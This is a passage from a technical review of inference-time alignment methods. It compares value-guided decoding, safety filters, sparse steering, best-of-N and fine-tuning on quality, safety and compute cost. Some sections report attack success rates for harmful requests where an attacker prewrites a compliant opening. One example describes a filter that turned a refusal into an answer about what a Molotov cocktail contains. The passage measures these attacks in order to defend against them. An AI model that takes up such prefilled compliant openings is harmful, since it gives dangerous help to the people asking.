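At α = 0.05, the filter changed 17% of the responses without making them safer overall. At most about 4 of those 17 percentage points were responses that were already safe, so the filter must have changed most of the unsafe ones without making them safe. A low threshold bars only the worst continuations, and the base model can probably reach a similar answer through those that remain. The filter clearly improves safety only at thresholds where it also changes a quarter or more of the safe responses.

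Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, giving all four methods the same value model. CARDS draws candidates from the base model and accepts each with a probability that depends on how its value compares with a target. The target rises as the response gets longer. The tests used three sets of prompts and three base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

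At a given level of safety, the filter's responses were much closer in meaning to the base model's than the other methods' responses were. They were also about as helpful or somewhat more so, except on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, where the filter had no advantage. Most of the difference came from prompts that the base model already answered safely. The other methods made some of those answers less safe and less helpful, while the filter mostly left them unchanged. On prompts that the base model answered unsafely, all four methods did about equally well. When the researchers added noise to the values, the filter's performance degraded less than Controlled Decoding's.

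Llama 3.1 8B both labelled the guide's training data and judged the results. The guide therefore learned to reproduce that model's safety judgments, including its mistakes. After revising the judge's instructions to match human labels more closely, the researchers agreed with it on 91.4% of 280 responses. Because all four methods used the same guide, this overlap probably inflates their safety gains more than it inflates the filter's lead.

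The similarity measure is a bigger problem for the comparison. The filter repeats the base model's text word for word until it first bars a token. ARGS always takes the highest-scoring token, and the other two methods can draw different tokens even when guidance has almost no effect. Two ordinary samples from the base model would also differ, so low similarity doesn't necessarily mean guidance pushed the text far from what the base model tends to write.

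Filtering can also make a safe response unsafe. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested safer interests. The filtered response began with the same words but diverged mid-sentence and described what such a device contains. Any change to a safe response brings this risk, because the base model then samples a new ending.

### Steering where the base model is unsure

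The filter still has to score a token at every step. Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), the method of Hu, Zhang and colleagues in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, decides whether to use the guide before scoring anything. It computes the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution:

−Σ p(z) ln p(z)

The entropy of the next-token distribution is 0 when one token has all the probability, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and 2.3 when ten are. If the entropy is above a threshold, SIA scores the ten most likely tokens and applies exponential reweighting. Otherwise it leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. The researchers reason that guidance can make the most difference where entropy is high, because the response could go in several directions at those points.

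Reweighting has little effect on any single token the base model is confident about, but the effect accumulates over a response. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and the guide scores the alternatives one unit of λ × value higher. Their combined probability rises from 1% to 2.7%, which adds about three unlikely tokens over 200 such choices. These are improvements if the guide's scores are accurate, but if the scores are noise, they are errors in places where the base model would rarely have made one.

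Hu and colleagues compared this entropy rule, or gate, with several others on two small base models. The others steered random tokens, only the first tokens of the response, or tokens chosen by how far back in the text the model's attention reached. The entropy rule worked best at almost every level of steering. Steering random tokens did poorly, so the benefit doesn't come just from steering less. Steering only the first tokens worked fairly well on harmful requests when few tokens were steered, but did badly on general instructions.

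In the main experiments, the best results usually came from steering between 20% and 80% of the tokens. Steering more tokens did not improve the responses further and sometimes made them worse. With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, the untuned Qwen3 models matched or beat their fine-tuned versions on most benchmarks. Llama 3 models did so only on safety. An entropy threshold of about 1.0 was close to the best across models and tasks. The same threshold selected more tokens on harmful requests, because the base models' predictions were less certain there.

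A separate test compares steering every token with steering only the uncertain ones, using harmful requests from HEx-PHI and general instructions from AlpacaEval. Each cell shows a score from a reward model not used in training, followed by a score from GPT-4o on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Benchmark and base model | Unguided | Every token | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, Qwen3 1.7B | −10.27 / 3.27 | 12.86 / 8.11 | 12.66 / 8.17 |
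| HEx-PHI, Qwen3 4B | 3.67 / 6.63 | 15.95 / 9.56 | 15.45 / 9.34 |
| HEx-PHI, Llama 3.2 3B | −23.34 / 1.53 | 1.34 / 5.49 | 0.95 / 5.33 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3 1.7B | 2.55 / 6.66 | 4.16 / 6.89 | 6.20 / 6.97 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3 4B | 2.39 / 7.17 | 9.70 / 7.18 | 11.07 / 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama 3.2 3B | −12.50 / 3.99 | 1.54 / 6.09 | 1.37 / 6.25 |

Steering every token was slightly better in five of the six comparisons on harmful requests, and SIA was better in five of the six on general instructions. Most of the differences are small, especially given that GPT-4o scored only 100 responses per benchmark. The clearest result is for Qwen3 4B on general instructions, where, by GPT-4o's scoring, steering every token brought no improvement and SIA brought a moderate one.

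At a fixed guidance strength, steering fewer tokens also reduces divergence from the base model, so SIA might do better partly because its guidance is weaker overall. Hu and colleagues address this by varying the strength. When they steered every token, stronger guidance often lowered the Qwen3 models' AlpacaEval scores. Steering fewer tokens let them use stronger guidance and get better results. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show more directly how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right tokens.

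Other methods detect uncertainty differently. Nudging, a 2025 method by Fei, Razeghi and Singh, takes tokens from a small aligned model whenever the base model's most likely token has a low probability. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang use entropy instead. When entropy is high, their method inserts a token chosen with the reward model's gradients, which indicate which replacements would raise the reward. They tested it on harmful requests in which the attacker had already written the start of a compliant answer. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time with the entropy rule and 32% when the method used the top token's probability. Entropy depends on the whole distribution, so it can distinguish a case where a top token with a probability of 0.4 has one likely alternative from a case where it has hundreds of unlikely ones.

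### Steering where the guide is confident

A base model can be uncertain at a point where the guide has nothing useful to add. Zhu, Li and colleagues therefore look at the guide's own uncertainty in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*. Their guide, taken from an earlier method called MARA, is a network of about 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects the token proposed by the base model. MARA runs the guide at every step, even though the guide gave accepting and rejecting nearly equal probability on most tokens.

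The TUSA method measures the guide's confidence by how far its probabilities are from an even split. It multiplies this by a score for how rare the proposed token is in a large collection of documents, so names and technical terms count for more than "the" or "of". The guide can reject the token only if the product exceeds a threshold based on the average for the previous ten tokens. After a rejection, the method considers the base model's next most likely token.

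TUSA left about half of the tokens to the base model. A response counted as a win over MARA only if it was both more helpful and more harmless, and as a loss only if it was worse on both. On general instructions, wins exceeded losses by about 5% of all comparisons. The margin was similar on three sets of harmful prompts, ranging from about 3% to 7% when averaged over the five base models. TUSA also beat, by 6% to 12%, a version that consulted the guide just as often but at random tokens.

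With confidence alone and no rarity score, the advantage over MARA was at most 4.5% in a test where the full method reached 11%. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each base model and benchmark, and the best share of guided tokens ranged from 27% to 67%. An operator who receives a mix of requests would have to choose one setting for all of them.

The combined measure also hides a trade-off. In nine comparisons with three Mistral models on harmful prompts, TUSA's responses were more helpful than MARA's in all nine but less harmless in eight. For one of these models, Zhu and colleagues report that TUSA led by 28.9% on helpfulness and trailed by 19.6% on harmlessness. These models were safer when the guide acted on every token, even though it was unsure of most of them.

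### The case for steering every token

With exact soft values, reweighting every token already solves the whole-response problem, so no gate could do better. It would also intervene only where the task requires, because it changes nothing where the candidate tokens have equal values. The argument for a gate therefore depends on errors in the guide, the compute needed to run it, or damage that the KL penalty doesn't capture. A finding by Hu and colleagues supports the explanation based on errors. When the guide was smaller than the base model, the best results often came from steering an even smaller share of the tokens.

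A preference such as tone may also depend on many small choices. Suppose each of 100 tokens offers the same slight chance to make a response sound warmer. For small changes, the reward grows in proportion to λ and the divergence in proportion to λ². Steering only 20 of the tokens, five times as strongly, would give the same total reward but five times the divergence. For this kind of preference, it is better to steer every token gently than a few strongly, as long as the guide is accurate.

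An entropy gate can also skip a token that matters. In the three-token example, the base model's entropy is 0.90, so a threshold of 1.0 would leave the choice to the base model, even though the candidates' values range from 0.2 to 0.9. The gate depends only on how widely the base model spreads its probability, not on how much the outcomes differ. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can have large effects later in the response. A filter checks the value of every proposed token, so low entropy can't cause it to skip one.

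When Lin and Zhang made the gate stricter by raising the entropy threshold from 1.5 to 2.0, inserted tokens fell from 9.7% of the response to 6.3%, and successful attacks on the first 100 HEx-PHI prompts rose from 26% to 38%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the share of inserted tokens to 16.2% but reduced successful attacks only to 25%. In this test, a few percent of the tokens accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, provided the method included the right ones.

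Similar evidence comes from reasoning tasks. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) used a value predictor to choose among candidate tokens at uncertain points in a solution. Accuracy rose with the number of interventions allowed, reaching 54.5% with 64, a gain of 4.3 points. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) instead replaced tokens where a base model and a stronger reasoning model disagreed most. Replacing about 4% of the tokens this way worked better than replacing 25% at random or the first 25%. But with a different pair of models, the method had to replace about 20% of the tokens to close most of the gap between them.

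*Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (2026) altered tokens at different positions and found that early changes were the most likely to affect the final output. A gate that triggers only after clear signs of trouble may therefore have less effect on that output.

Sparse steering suits reasoning tasks and refusals best, because one wrong step or one compliant opening can decide the outcome. None of these experiments isolates tone, and the closest evidence comes from general instructions. Hu and colleagues found that uncertain tokens were spread fairly evenly through responses to these instructions, but were concentrated near the start of responses to harmful requests. This fits the idea that helpfulness depends on choices throughout the text, and it explains why steering only the opening worked badly. SIA still did slightly better than dense steering on general instructions,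 so many of the tokens it left unsteered evidently didn't need guidance.

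## Whether guidance matches fine-tuning and best-of-N

### The case for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so it can alter how a model interprets a request and plans a reply. A guide only reweights the tokens that the base model proposes, and usually only the most likely ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guided models therefore can't find good responses that lie entirely outside what the base model typically writes. Fine-tuning on responses from people or a stronger model can teach the model to write things it almost never wrote before. The tuned model then runs without a second network to store or call.

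Fine-tuning is also standard practice. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which proposes a decoding method, calls it the predominant approach to alignment. Mudgal, Han, Liu, Chittepu and their respective colleagues report only experiments, and none describes a deployed product that uses a value guide. Mudgal and colleagues mention production only as a hypothetical setting in which the base model changes often.

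Best-of-N is more common in practice, partly as an aid to fine-tuning. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used inference-time methods. It also reports that developers of leading models use such methods throughout post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Han and colleagues wrote in 2024 that best-of-N required too much computation for real-world deployment. Both statements can be true, since generating 128 samples per prompt may be practical when producing training data but not when answering every user.

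With exact soft values, a guide would sample from the same distribution that RLHF aims for. Which method produces better text therefore depends on how closely each approaches that distribution with real networks and limited data, not on how widely each is used.

### What reward curves and judges can hide

Any method can get more reward by moving further from the base model, so researchers often plot average reward against KL divergence from that model. They run a guide at several strengths, fine-tune several models with different KL penalties, and vary N for best-of-N. The better method gets more reward at the same divergence.

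Best-of-N is very hard to beat on such a curve. Suppose the same score both picks the response and decides which of two responses wins. The best of N samples then beats one fresh sample with probability N/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-16 wins 94.1% of the time at a divergence of 1.835 nats. The lowest possible divergence for that win rate is 1.833 nats. Reaching it requires reweighting whole responses exponentially by their rank. Best-of-4 wins 80% of the time at a divergence of 0.64 nats, and the minimum for that win rate is 0.62 nats. Under these conditions, a guide could match best-of-N with fewer samples, but it could hardly improve on best-of-N's tradeoff between win rate and divergence.

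Reward models are imperfect, and theorists disagree about how much that harms best-of-N. Some earlier analyses measured the average true reward of its responses and found it suboptimal. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead measure the win rate and prove that properly tuned best-of-N is optimal under mild conditions on the base model and the reward model.

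Divergence figures from different papers may not be comparable. Mudgal and colleagues sum the divergence over the whole response and plot values up to 10 nats, while Liu and colleagues measure it per token. If Liu and colleagues' figure of 0.3 nats per token is an average, it would amount to 30 nats over a 100-token response, far beyond the point at which Mudgal and colleagues saw overfitting. Han and colleagues' dialogue curves, which stop at 0.5 nats, are also on a different scale from Mudgal and colleagues'.

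Reward can also rise while the text gets worse. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) shows this for ARGS, which guides decoding with an ordinary reward model. As guidance became stronger, the reward rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the base model's fell.

Researchers therefore add a judge model that compares or grades responses, but the choice of judge can reverse a result. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) had several judges grade the same stored answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions. One set of answers came from a model that had reviewed and revised its first attempt. Revision raised the share of answers graded truthful and informative by 3.1 percentage points with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and by 2.7 points with a Qwen model, but lowered it by 3.9 points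 with GPT-6 Astra. The grades differed mainly on revisions that were longer than the original answers. Sun didn't test value guides, but guided and fine-tuned responses can also differ in length, so how a judge grades longer answers could decide the comparison.

### Controlled Decoding's experiments

Mudgal and colleagues ran their main experiments on PaLM 2-XXS, a very small Google model, and built the guide from the same model. They compared guidance with best-of-N, PPO, DPO and IPO (identity preference optimisation), a variant of DPO that adds protection against overfitting. DPO and IPO usually learn from a fixed set of preference pairs. In these experiments, the language model generated new pairs and the reward model ranked them, so fine-tuning and guidance optimised the same reward.

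The first experiment rewarded long responses. Length is a useful test because it can be measured exactly and a model can earn the reward only by writing longer responses. Token-by-token guidance gave a better balance between length and divergence than any of the fine-tuned models. Block-wise guidance with CD-Q did better still. Choosing among 6 candidates per block gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-N with 50 complete responses.

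The second experiment used a reward for helpful and harmless dialogue, and the much larger PaLM 2-L compared each response with one from the base model. Token-by-token guidance improved the responses little. Block-wise guidance improved them substantially and clearly beat PPO and IPO, but it didn't match best-of-N.

Token-by-token guidance may suit length because length depends largely on one token, the one that ends the response. A guide can lengthen the text by making that token less likely. Helpfulness rarely depends so clearly on the next token. The guides picked the better of two complete responses only 63% of the time, so they probably could not reliably rank prefixes that differed by one token. Two 32-token blocks can differ much more, which makes them easier to rank.

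Part of the improvement in dialogue may be due to length, because guidance towards helpfulness and harmlessness also made the responses longer. When Mudgal and colleagues added a penalty to keep the length unchanged, the win rate fell.

The summarisation experiment compared block-wise CD-Q with only IPO and best-of-N, again using PaLM 2-L as the judge, so it provides no evidence about token-by-token guidance, PPO or DPO on summaries. Block-wise CD-Q beat IPO but lost to best-of-N.

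In the dialogue test, the longest blocks, at 32 tokens, worked best. Mudgal and colleagues didn't try longer ones because the savings over best-of-N would disappear. Their upper bound on divergence probably exaggerates the disadvantage of short blocks, because it adds the same amount for every block. When blocks are only two or three tokens long, a base model often generates identical candidates, and choosing among those causes no divergence.

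Guidance also worked on top of fine-tuning. Mudgal and colleagues applied the same guide to a DPO model that had diverged about 2.5 nats from the base model, and block-wise guidance with 8 candidates added another 2.5 nats. The combination performed about as well as guiding the base model with 32 candidates at the same total divergence, and slightly better than guidance alone at larger divergences. But best-of-4 improved the DPO model just as much as block-wise guidance with 4 candidates. On the length task, guiding the base model beat DPO followed by best-of-N for every number of candidates they tried.

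Mudgal and colleagues conclude that block-wise guidance and best-of-N consistently give better results for the same divergence than token-by-token guidance or reinforcement learning. They found this even though their measurements somewhat favour the fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning optimises divergence over the whole response, whereas the guide's objective covers one token at a time.

### Value Augmented Sampling's experiments

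Han and colleagues judged token-by-token guidance more favourably, using their method, Value Augmented Sampling. They started from 7-billion-parameter Llama models they had trained on example responses. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the guided response to each alternative. The figures for summarisation are averages over three separate goals: accuracy to the source, coverage of the main ideas and conciseness.

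| Alternative | Summaries (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.0 | 80.3 |
| PPO | 60.1 | 66.9 |
| PPO with tree search | 57.0 | not tested |
| FUDGE | 59.7 | 65.0 |
| DPO | not tested | 65.3 |
| Best-of-128 | 49.1 | 54.3 |

The guide clearly beat PPO on summaries and roughly matched best-of-128. On conciseness, PPO earned a higher reward, but GPT-4 preferred the guided summaries in 56% of comparisons. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that PPO exploited the reward model. With tree search and the same amount of computation as the guide, PPO was somewhat more competitive.

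The paper gives two different win rates for the guide against DPO on dialogue. The text reports 55%, while the figure shows 65.25%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points across three runs. The figure also shows 54.25% against best-of-128, so the number in the text may come from the wrong bar. Both numbers favour the guide, but only narrowly if 55% is correct.

Han and colleagues also tested the dialogue models on MT-Bench, which contains conversations on subjects such as mathematics and the humanities. The starting model scored 3.38, the DPO model 3.91 and the guided model 4.29. The guide's training data did not include these conversations, so its advantage wasn't limited to the kind of dialogue it was trained on.

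### Why the two papers disagree

Han and colleagues probably had a better guide. Their main value model had 7 billion parameters, and replacing it with a 1-billion-parameter model lowered the dialogue win rate over the starting model from 80% to 68%. Their guide also scored candidate tokens one at a time and learned partly from its own later predictions. The dialogue result against FUDGE in the table shows the benefit of that training target.

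Their fine-tuned baselines were probably weaker too. They trained DPO on the fixed preference dataset, whereas Mudgal and colleagues trained it on fresh responses ranked by the reward model. PPO never trained stably on the dialogue data, so beating it is little evidence that guidance would beat a well-trained PPO model. The two papers also used different judges, and neither tested its results with the other's judge.

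A later experiment by Liu and colleagues changed two of these conditions at once. They used a 1-billion-parameter guide to steer Llama 3 8B on the same dialogue dataset and trained DPO on fresh responses. The ranking reversed, with DPO beating Han and colleagues' method both in GPT-4's judgments and on reward, about 1.65 against 1.5. A weaker guide or a stronger DPO baseline could explain the reversal, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

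Liu and colleagues' own guide, which also trained on guided responses, did beat DPO on both measures, with a reward of 1.75. However, it reweighted blocks of text instead of single tokens, because pilot experiments had found that this kept the benefits and ran faster. The result may therefore not count as a win for strictly token-by-token guidance.

### Comparisons on newer models

Results from 2025 and 2026 don't show that token-by-token guidance generally matches fine-tuning, though it can equal or beat DPO in some tests. GenARM narrowly beat DPO in dialogue. PARGS beat DPO and roughly equalled PPO on summaries but lost to DPO in dialogue. Best-of-N and block-wise guidance have a stronger record, especially where a score reliably identifies a good answer.

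Chittepu and colleagues report the evidence least favourable to guidance. They used Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, first trained on example responses, and scored each response by its helpfulness reward minus a weighted measure of harm. CD-Q, ARGS and PARGS used this score to guide individual tokens, while best-of-N used it to rank complete responses. The fine-tuned baselines were Safe-RLHF, which maximises helpfulness while limiting average harm, and SafeDPO, a variant of DPO with the same aim.

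Separate 7-billion-parameter models graded responses to 1,024 prompts for helpfulness and harm. With Llama, all three token-by-token methods produced less harmful but also less helpful responses than the unguided starting model. Best-of-N was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

GPT-4o-mini also put Safe-RLHF first, but it rated CD-Q much higher than the separate graders did. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlated at 0.73 across methods and settings, compared with 0.13 for the separate graders. It may have given safe but unhelpful responses credit for helpfulness. Even so, it rated the fine-tuned models above the guided ones.

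This result is a strong warning about token-by-token guidance, but not a definitive test of value models. Only one of the three guides, CD-Q, learned to predict the reward of the finished response. Its code wasn't available, so Chittepu and colleagues wrote their own version with help from language models, and a better implementation might get better results. They also set the weight on harm with a calculation that is exact only for complete responses, which suits best-of-N better than token-by-token guidance.

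Another test of guidance is how close it brings an untuned base model to the developer's own fine-tuned version. Sparse steering closed the gap on most benchmarks for Qwen3, but only on safety for Llama 3. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* attributes the remaining gap to the Llama base models' lack of fluency. Steering about 20% of the tokens roughly matched best-of-8, but this best-of-8 ranked responses with the value model instead of the reward model, which may have made it weaker than usual.

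*The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly uneven result with a reward model that scores only complete responses. The method samples four responses, keeps the best, and then tries twelve times to improve it. Each time, it cuts the response at a random block boundary and has the base model rewrite everything after the cut. It always accepts a rewrite with a higher reward and sometimes accepts one with a lower reward. For example, a rewrite that scores half a standard deviation lower has a 17% chance of acceptance. Accepting some worse rewrites keeps the output close to what the base model would write, as the KL penalty does in RLHF.

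The rewriting method that Wang and colleagues tested raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score of the Qwen3 8B base model from 8.8 to 44.5, but raised Llama 3 8B's score only from 1.5 to 3.9. This suggests that the result depends heavily on what the base model can already do. They report that base models using the method come much closer to the scores of their fine-tuned versions and sometimes exceed them. However, their main tests don't include best-of-16, which would score the same number of responses, so they don't show whether rewriting responses works better than simply selecting the best one.

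The two kinds of model can also behave differently despite similar average scores. Wang and colleagues recorded which of 1,000 questions each model answered correctly. Guidance raised the correlation between the base models and their fine-tuned versions from 0.26 to 0.39, so the models still succeeded on quite different questions.

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares further fine-tuning with guidance on two already tuned models, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for mathematics and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for general requests. The fine-tuning method is a form of DPO that trains a separate output layer for each goal. The guide chooses among several candidate steps, such as paragraphs of a solution. Each guided result in the table uses a guide trained for that row's quality. The starting scores differ slightly because the two experiments generated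 text differently.

| Quality | Fine-tuning, before and after | Guidance, before and after | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: accuracy | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.69 → 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics: engagement | 0.50 → 0.87 | 0.51 → 0.72 | 0.91 |
| General: helpfulness | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.72 |
| General: honesty | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.52 |
| General: truthfulness | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.19 → 0.33 | 0.36 |

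The paper concludes that guidance works best for goals with checkable answers, while fine-tuning is the better starting point for subjective ones. The mathematics results fit this, since guidance raised accuracy by 11 points and fine-tuning by about one, but fine-tuning did much more to make the explanations engaging. The general results fit less well, because guidance also had the larger gains in helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. However, those scores may favour guidance, because they came from trained reward models and the guides were reward models for the same qualities.

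Combining guidance with fine-tuning avoided a trade-off between accuracy and engagement. Steering the original mathematics model towards accuracy gave an accuracy of 0.80 but lowered its engagement score from 0.51 to 0.46. Steering the further-tuned model gave the same accuracy with an engagement score of 0.86.

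## What guidance costs at inference

Guiding a frozen model with a value model adds computation to every token for as long as the system is in use. Fine-tuning the model to the same preference adds computation only during training, because the fine-tuned model takes as much compute to run as the original.

### The work behind each token

Let B be the computation the base model uses to process one token, and G the computation the guide uses. If both models cache their intermediate results for earlier tokens, they process only the new token at each step. Han and colleagues compare fine-tuning, guidance and best-of-N without caching, so the computation in their formulas grows with the square of the response length, but the ratios between the methods are the same.

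| Method | Computation per token of the final response |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | B |
| Token-level guidance, k candidates scored separately | B + kG |
| Token-level guidance, all candidates scored in one pass | B + G |
| Token-level guidance with a tuned and an untuned model | B + 2G |
| Block-wise guidance, K candidate blocks | K(B + G) |
| Best-of-N | N(B + G) |

Block-wise guidance takes at least as much computation as best-of-N with the same number of candidates. It saves computation only when it can match best-of-N with fewer candidates, as when Mudgal and colleagues used 6 candidates per block to match best-of-N with 50 complete responses.

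Rashid and colleagues estimate the computation in the second row by counting two operations per parameter for each pass. Their guide, built on the DeBERTa-v3-large network, has about 0.3 billion parameters outside its word embeddings, so scoring ten candidates takes as much computation as one pass through a model with 3 billion. Llama 2 7B has 6.4 billion such parameters, so the guide adds 0.47 times the base model's computation. For GPT-2 large, which has 0.7 billion, the guide adds 4.3 times. Best-of-10 adds 9 times in both cases, before scoring. Scoring the ten responses with the same network would add another 0.47 times for Llama 2 7B or 4.3 times for GPT-2 large.

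The estimate of 0.47 is too low for this guide because it assumes that scoring a candidate takes one token's worth of computation, which is true only if the guide processes text from left to right and can cache the prefix. DeBERTa attends in both directions, so a new token changes the activations for all the earlier ones, and the model has to process the whole text again for each candidate. With a 100-token prefix, the overhead would be about 47 times the base model's computation. Best-of-N avoids this repeated processing because it scores each response only once.

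Han and colleagues used a guide as large as the base model and scored 20 candidates, so each token took 21 passes. Best-of-128 needs 128 passes per token before scoring, which is why they claim that guidance takes at least six times less computation. Their 1-billion-parameter guide would cut the total to about four passes, but it steered less well than the larger one.

### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

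Fine-tuning overtakes guidance once the extra computation at inference exceeds what the developer saved on training:

break-even tokens = (cost of fine-tuning − cost of training the guide) / extra cost per token

Suppose the base model is Llama 2 7B and a developer has 160,000 preference pairs, about the size of the Anthropic HH dataset, with 512 tokens in every response. One round of training then covers 164 million tokens. Let B and G be the computation needed to run the base model and the guide on one token. Training a model takes about three times as much computation as running it, and DPO also runs a frozen reference copy of the base model, so fine-tuning takes 4B per token. Training the guide on the same text takes 3G per token.

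| Guide | Extra computation per token | Break-even tokens | Responses of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion parameters, 10 candidates, cached prefix | 0.47B | 1.35 billion | 6.7 million |
| The same, rereading a 100-token prefix | 47B | 13 million | 67,000 |
| As large as the base model, 20 candidates, cached prefix | 20B | 8 million | 41,000 |

A service that writes 100,000 responses a day would reach the first break-even point after about two months and the other two within a day. The small cached guide is clearly cheaper for a research project or a preference that will soon change, and fine-tuning for a popular product with a stable preference.

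The calculation assumes that fine-tuning works the first time, but it did not for Han and colleagues when they used PPO. Twenty full runs, each using as much compute as the one in the example, would multiply the first two break-even points by about 21. The third would grow by a factor of 77, to about 630 million tokens, because a single run in that row takes only a third more compute than training the guide. PPO also has to generate new responses throughout training, which would raise the break-even points further. The third row, however, leaves out the compute for generating the rollouts that a value model learns from, and including it would lower that row's break-even point.

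Rashid and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning is prohibitively expensive for many users is hard to sustain at this scale. The DPO run in the example needs about 8 × 10^18 operations, or some 19 hours on one A100, a common data-centre GPU, at 40% of its peak speed. Memory is often the harder limit, but Rashid and colleagues trained their own DPO models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and needs much less memory. The claim is more convincing for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

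### Cheaper scores

The largest saving would come from a guide that scores the whole vocabulary in one pass. For Han and colleagues' guide, this would reduce the total from 21 passes per token to 2. But such a guide scores rare tokens unreliably, because each of the 32,000 outputs has its own weights in the last layer, and few rollouts ever update the weights for a rare token. A guide that takes the candidate as input instead processes it through layers that are used for all text and have already been trained on a huge amount of it.

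Bad scores for rare tokens can also spread during training. Han and colleagues compared two ways of computing the target for a prefix from the network's own predictions. One averaged the predicted scores of all possible next tokens, as CD-Q does, and the other used only the score of the token that actually came next. The full average performed much worse, even though it should be less noisy. They suspect this was because it included the arbitrary scores of rare tokens, which the other method mostly avoided. Results were similar whether they considered the 20 or the 2,000 most likely tokens during decoding, but got worse beyond 2,000.

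Building a scorer that reliably rates every possible next token in one pass has been described as an open problem. The loss of accuracy from one-pass scoring may be acceptable on some tasks, since the one-pass version of Q♯ was only one percentage point less accurate in mathematics. Guides that are themselves language models, such as GenARM's, already score every token in one pass.

A guide can also reduce computation by reusing the base model's work. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, the guide is a three-layer network that reads the base model's hidden states, the internal results from which the base model also computes its next prediction. The base model has to process a candidate token before the guide can score it. If the filter accepts the candidate, the base model would have had to process it anyway to predict the following token, so only rejected candidates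 add much computation.

The measured speeds fit this account. On the Anthropic HH prompts, with up to 40 candidates per token, the filter generated 69 tokens per second at its most lenient setting, 62 at a middle setting and 45 at its strictest. Raising the limit from 10 candidates to 80 reduced the speed from 70 to 67 tokens per second at the most lenient setting and from 49 to 40 at the strictest.

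Steering fewer tokens also reduces compute, though less than proportionally. Suppose a guide as large as the base model scores ten candidates at a fifth of the positions. Scoring then takes an average of two guide passes per token, on top of the base model's own pass. The guide must also process the tokens it didn't steer before it can score the next candidates, which adds 0.8 of a pass. The total is 3.8 passes per token, compared with 16 for best-of-8 with an equally large scorer. Hu and colleagues also estimate that this level of steering uses a quarter of the compute of best-of-8, which it roughly matched in quality.

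### Letting a smaller model write the draft

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model without changing the distribution of its output. A small draft model writes several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass, which takes about as long as generating one token. The algorithm accepts or rejects each token by comparing the probabilities the two models assign to it. Two methods combine this idea with a reward model that scores the steps of a solution during generation.

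*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simpler method. The draft model writes one reasoning step and the reward model scores it. If the score is above a threshold, the step stays. Otherwise the large model writes a replacement. This took up to 4.4 times less computation than unguided decoding with the large model alone. However, the method keeps any step with a high score, even if the large model would almost never have written it, so the reward model's mistakes matter more than in methods that also use the large model's probabilities.

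Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, bring those probabilities back in. Their method handles each reasoning step as follows:

1. The small model writes n versions of the step.
2. The large model computes the probability of each version, which takes one parallel pass and no new text.
3. Each version y receives the corrected score r(y) + (1/λ) ln( p_large(y) / p_small(y) ).
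4. The method draws one version with probability proportional to e^(λ × corrected score).
5. If the chosen version's corrected score is below a threshold, the large model writes n versions itself, and the method draws one of those by reward alone.

The correction works because exponentiating the added logarithm gives the ratio p_large/p_small. The small model produces each draft with probability p_small, so multiplying by this ratio gives the draft the weight it would have had if the large model had written it. With enough drafts, the result approaches exponential reweighting of the large model's own steps.

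If rewards range from 0 to 1 and λ is 5, the proof requires about 12,800 drafts per step to guarantee a divergence below one nat, even when the two models are identical. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is. On mathematics and science questions, the method was more accurate than Liao and colleagues' method and than sampling from the small model alone. It took up to 28% less time than sampling the same number of steps from the large model. However, each model ran on its own GPU, so the method used three GPUs, while sampling from the large model needs two.

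Geuter and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of generating the n versions with ordinary speculative decoding, which they point out performs poorly with many parallel samples. At large batch sizes, one modern speculative decoding system generated up to 50% fewer tokens per second than the large model alone. Both reward-guided methods depend on natural breaks between steps and were tested on problems with checkable answers, so it is uncertain how much they would save on open-ended conversation.

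### Time and memory

When a GPU generates text for a single user, extra computation may add little time. The GPU spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, so it can process 20 candidates in little more time than one. On an A100, Han and colleagues found that guidance with 20 candidates was about 4.4 times faster than best-of-128, a smaller advantage than the sixfold difference in computation. Best-of-128 took less than 16 times as long as ordinary decoding, although it generates 128 times as much text. Their timings exclude the reward model's scoring.

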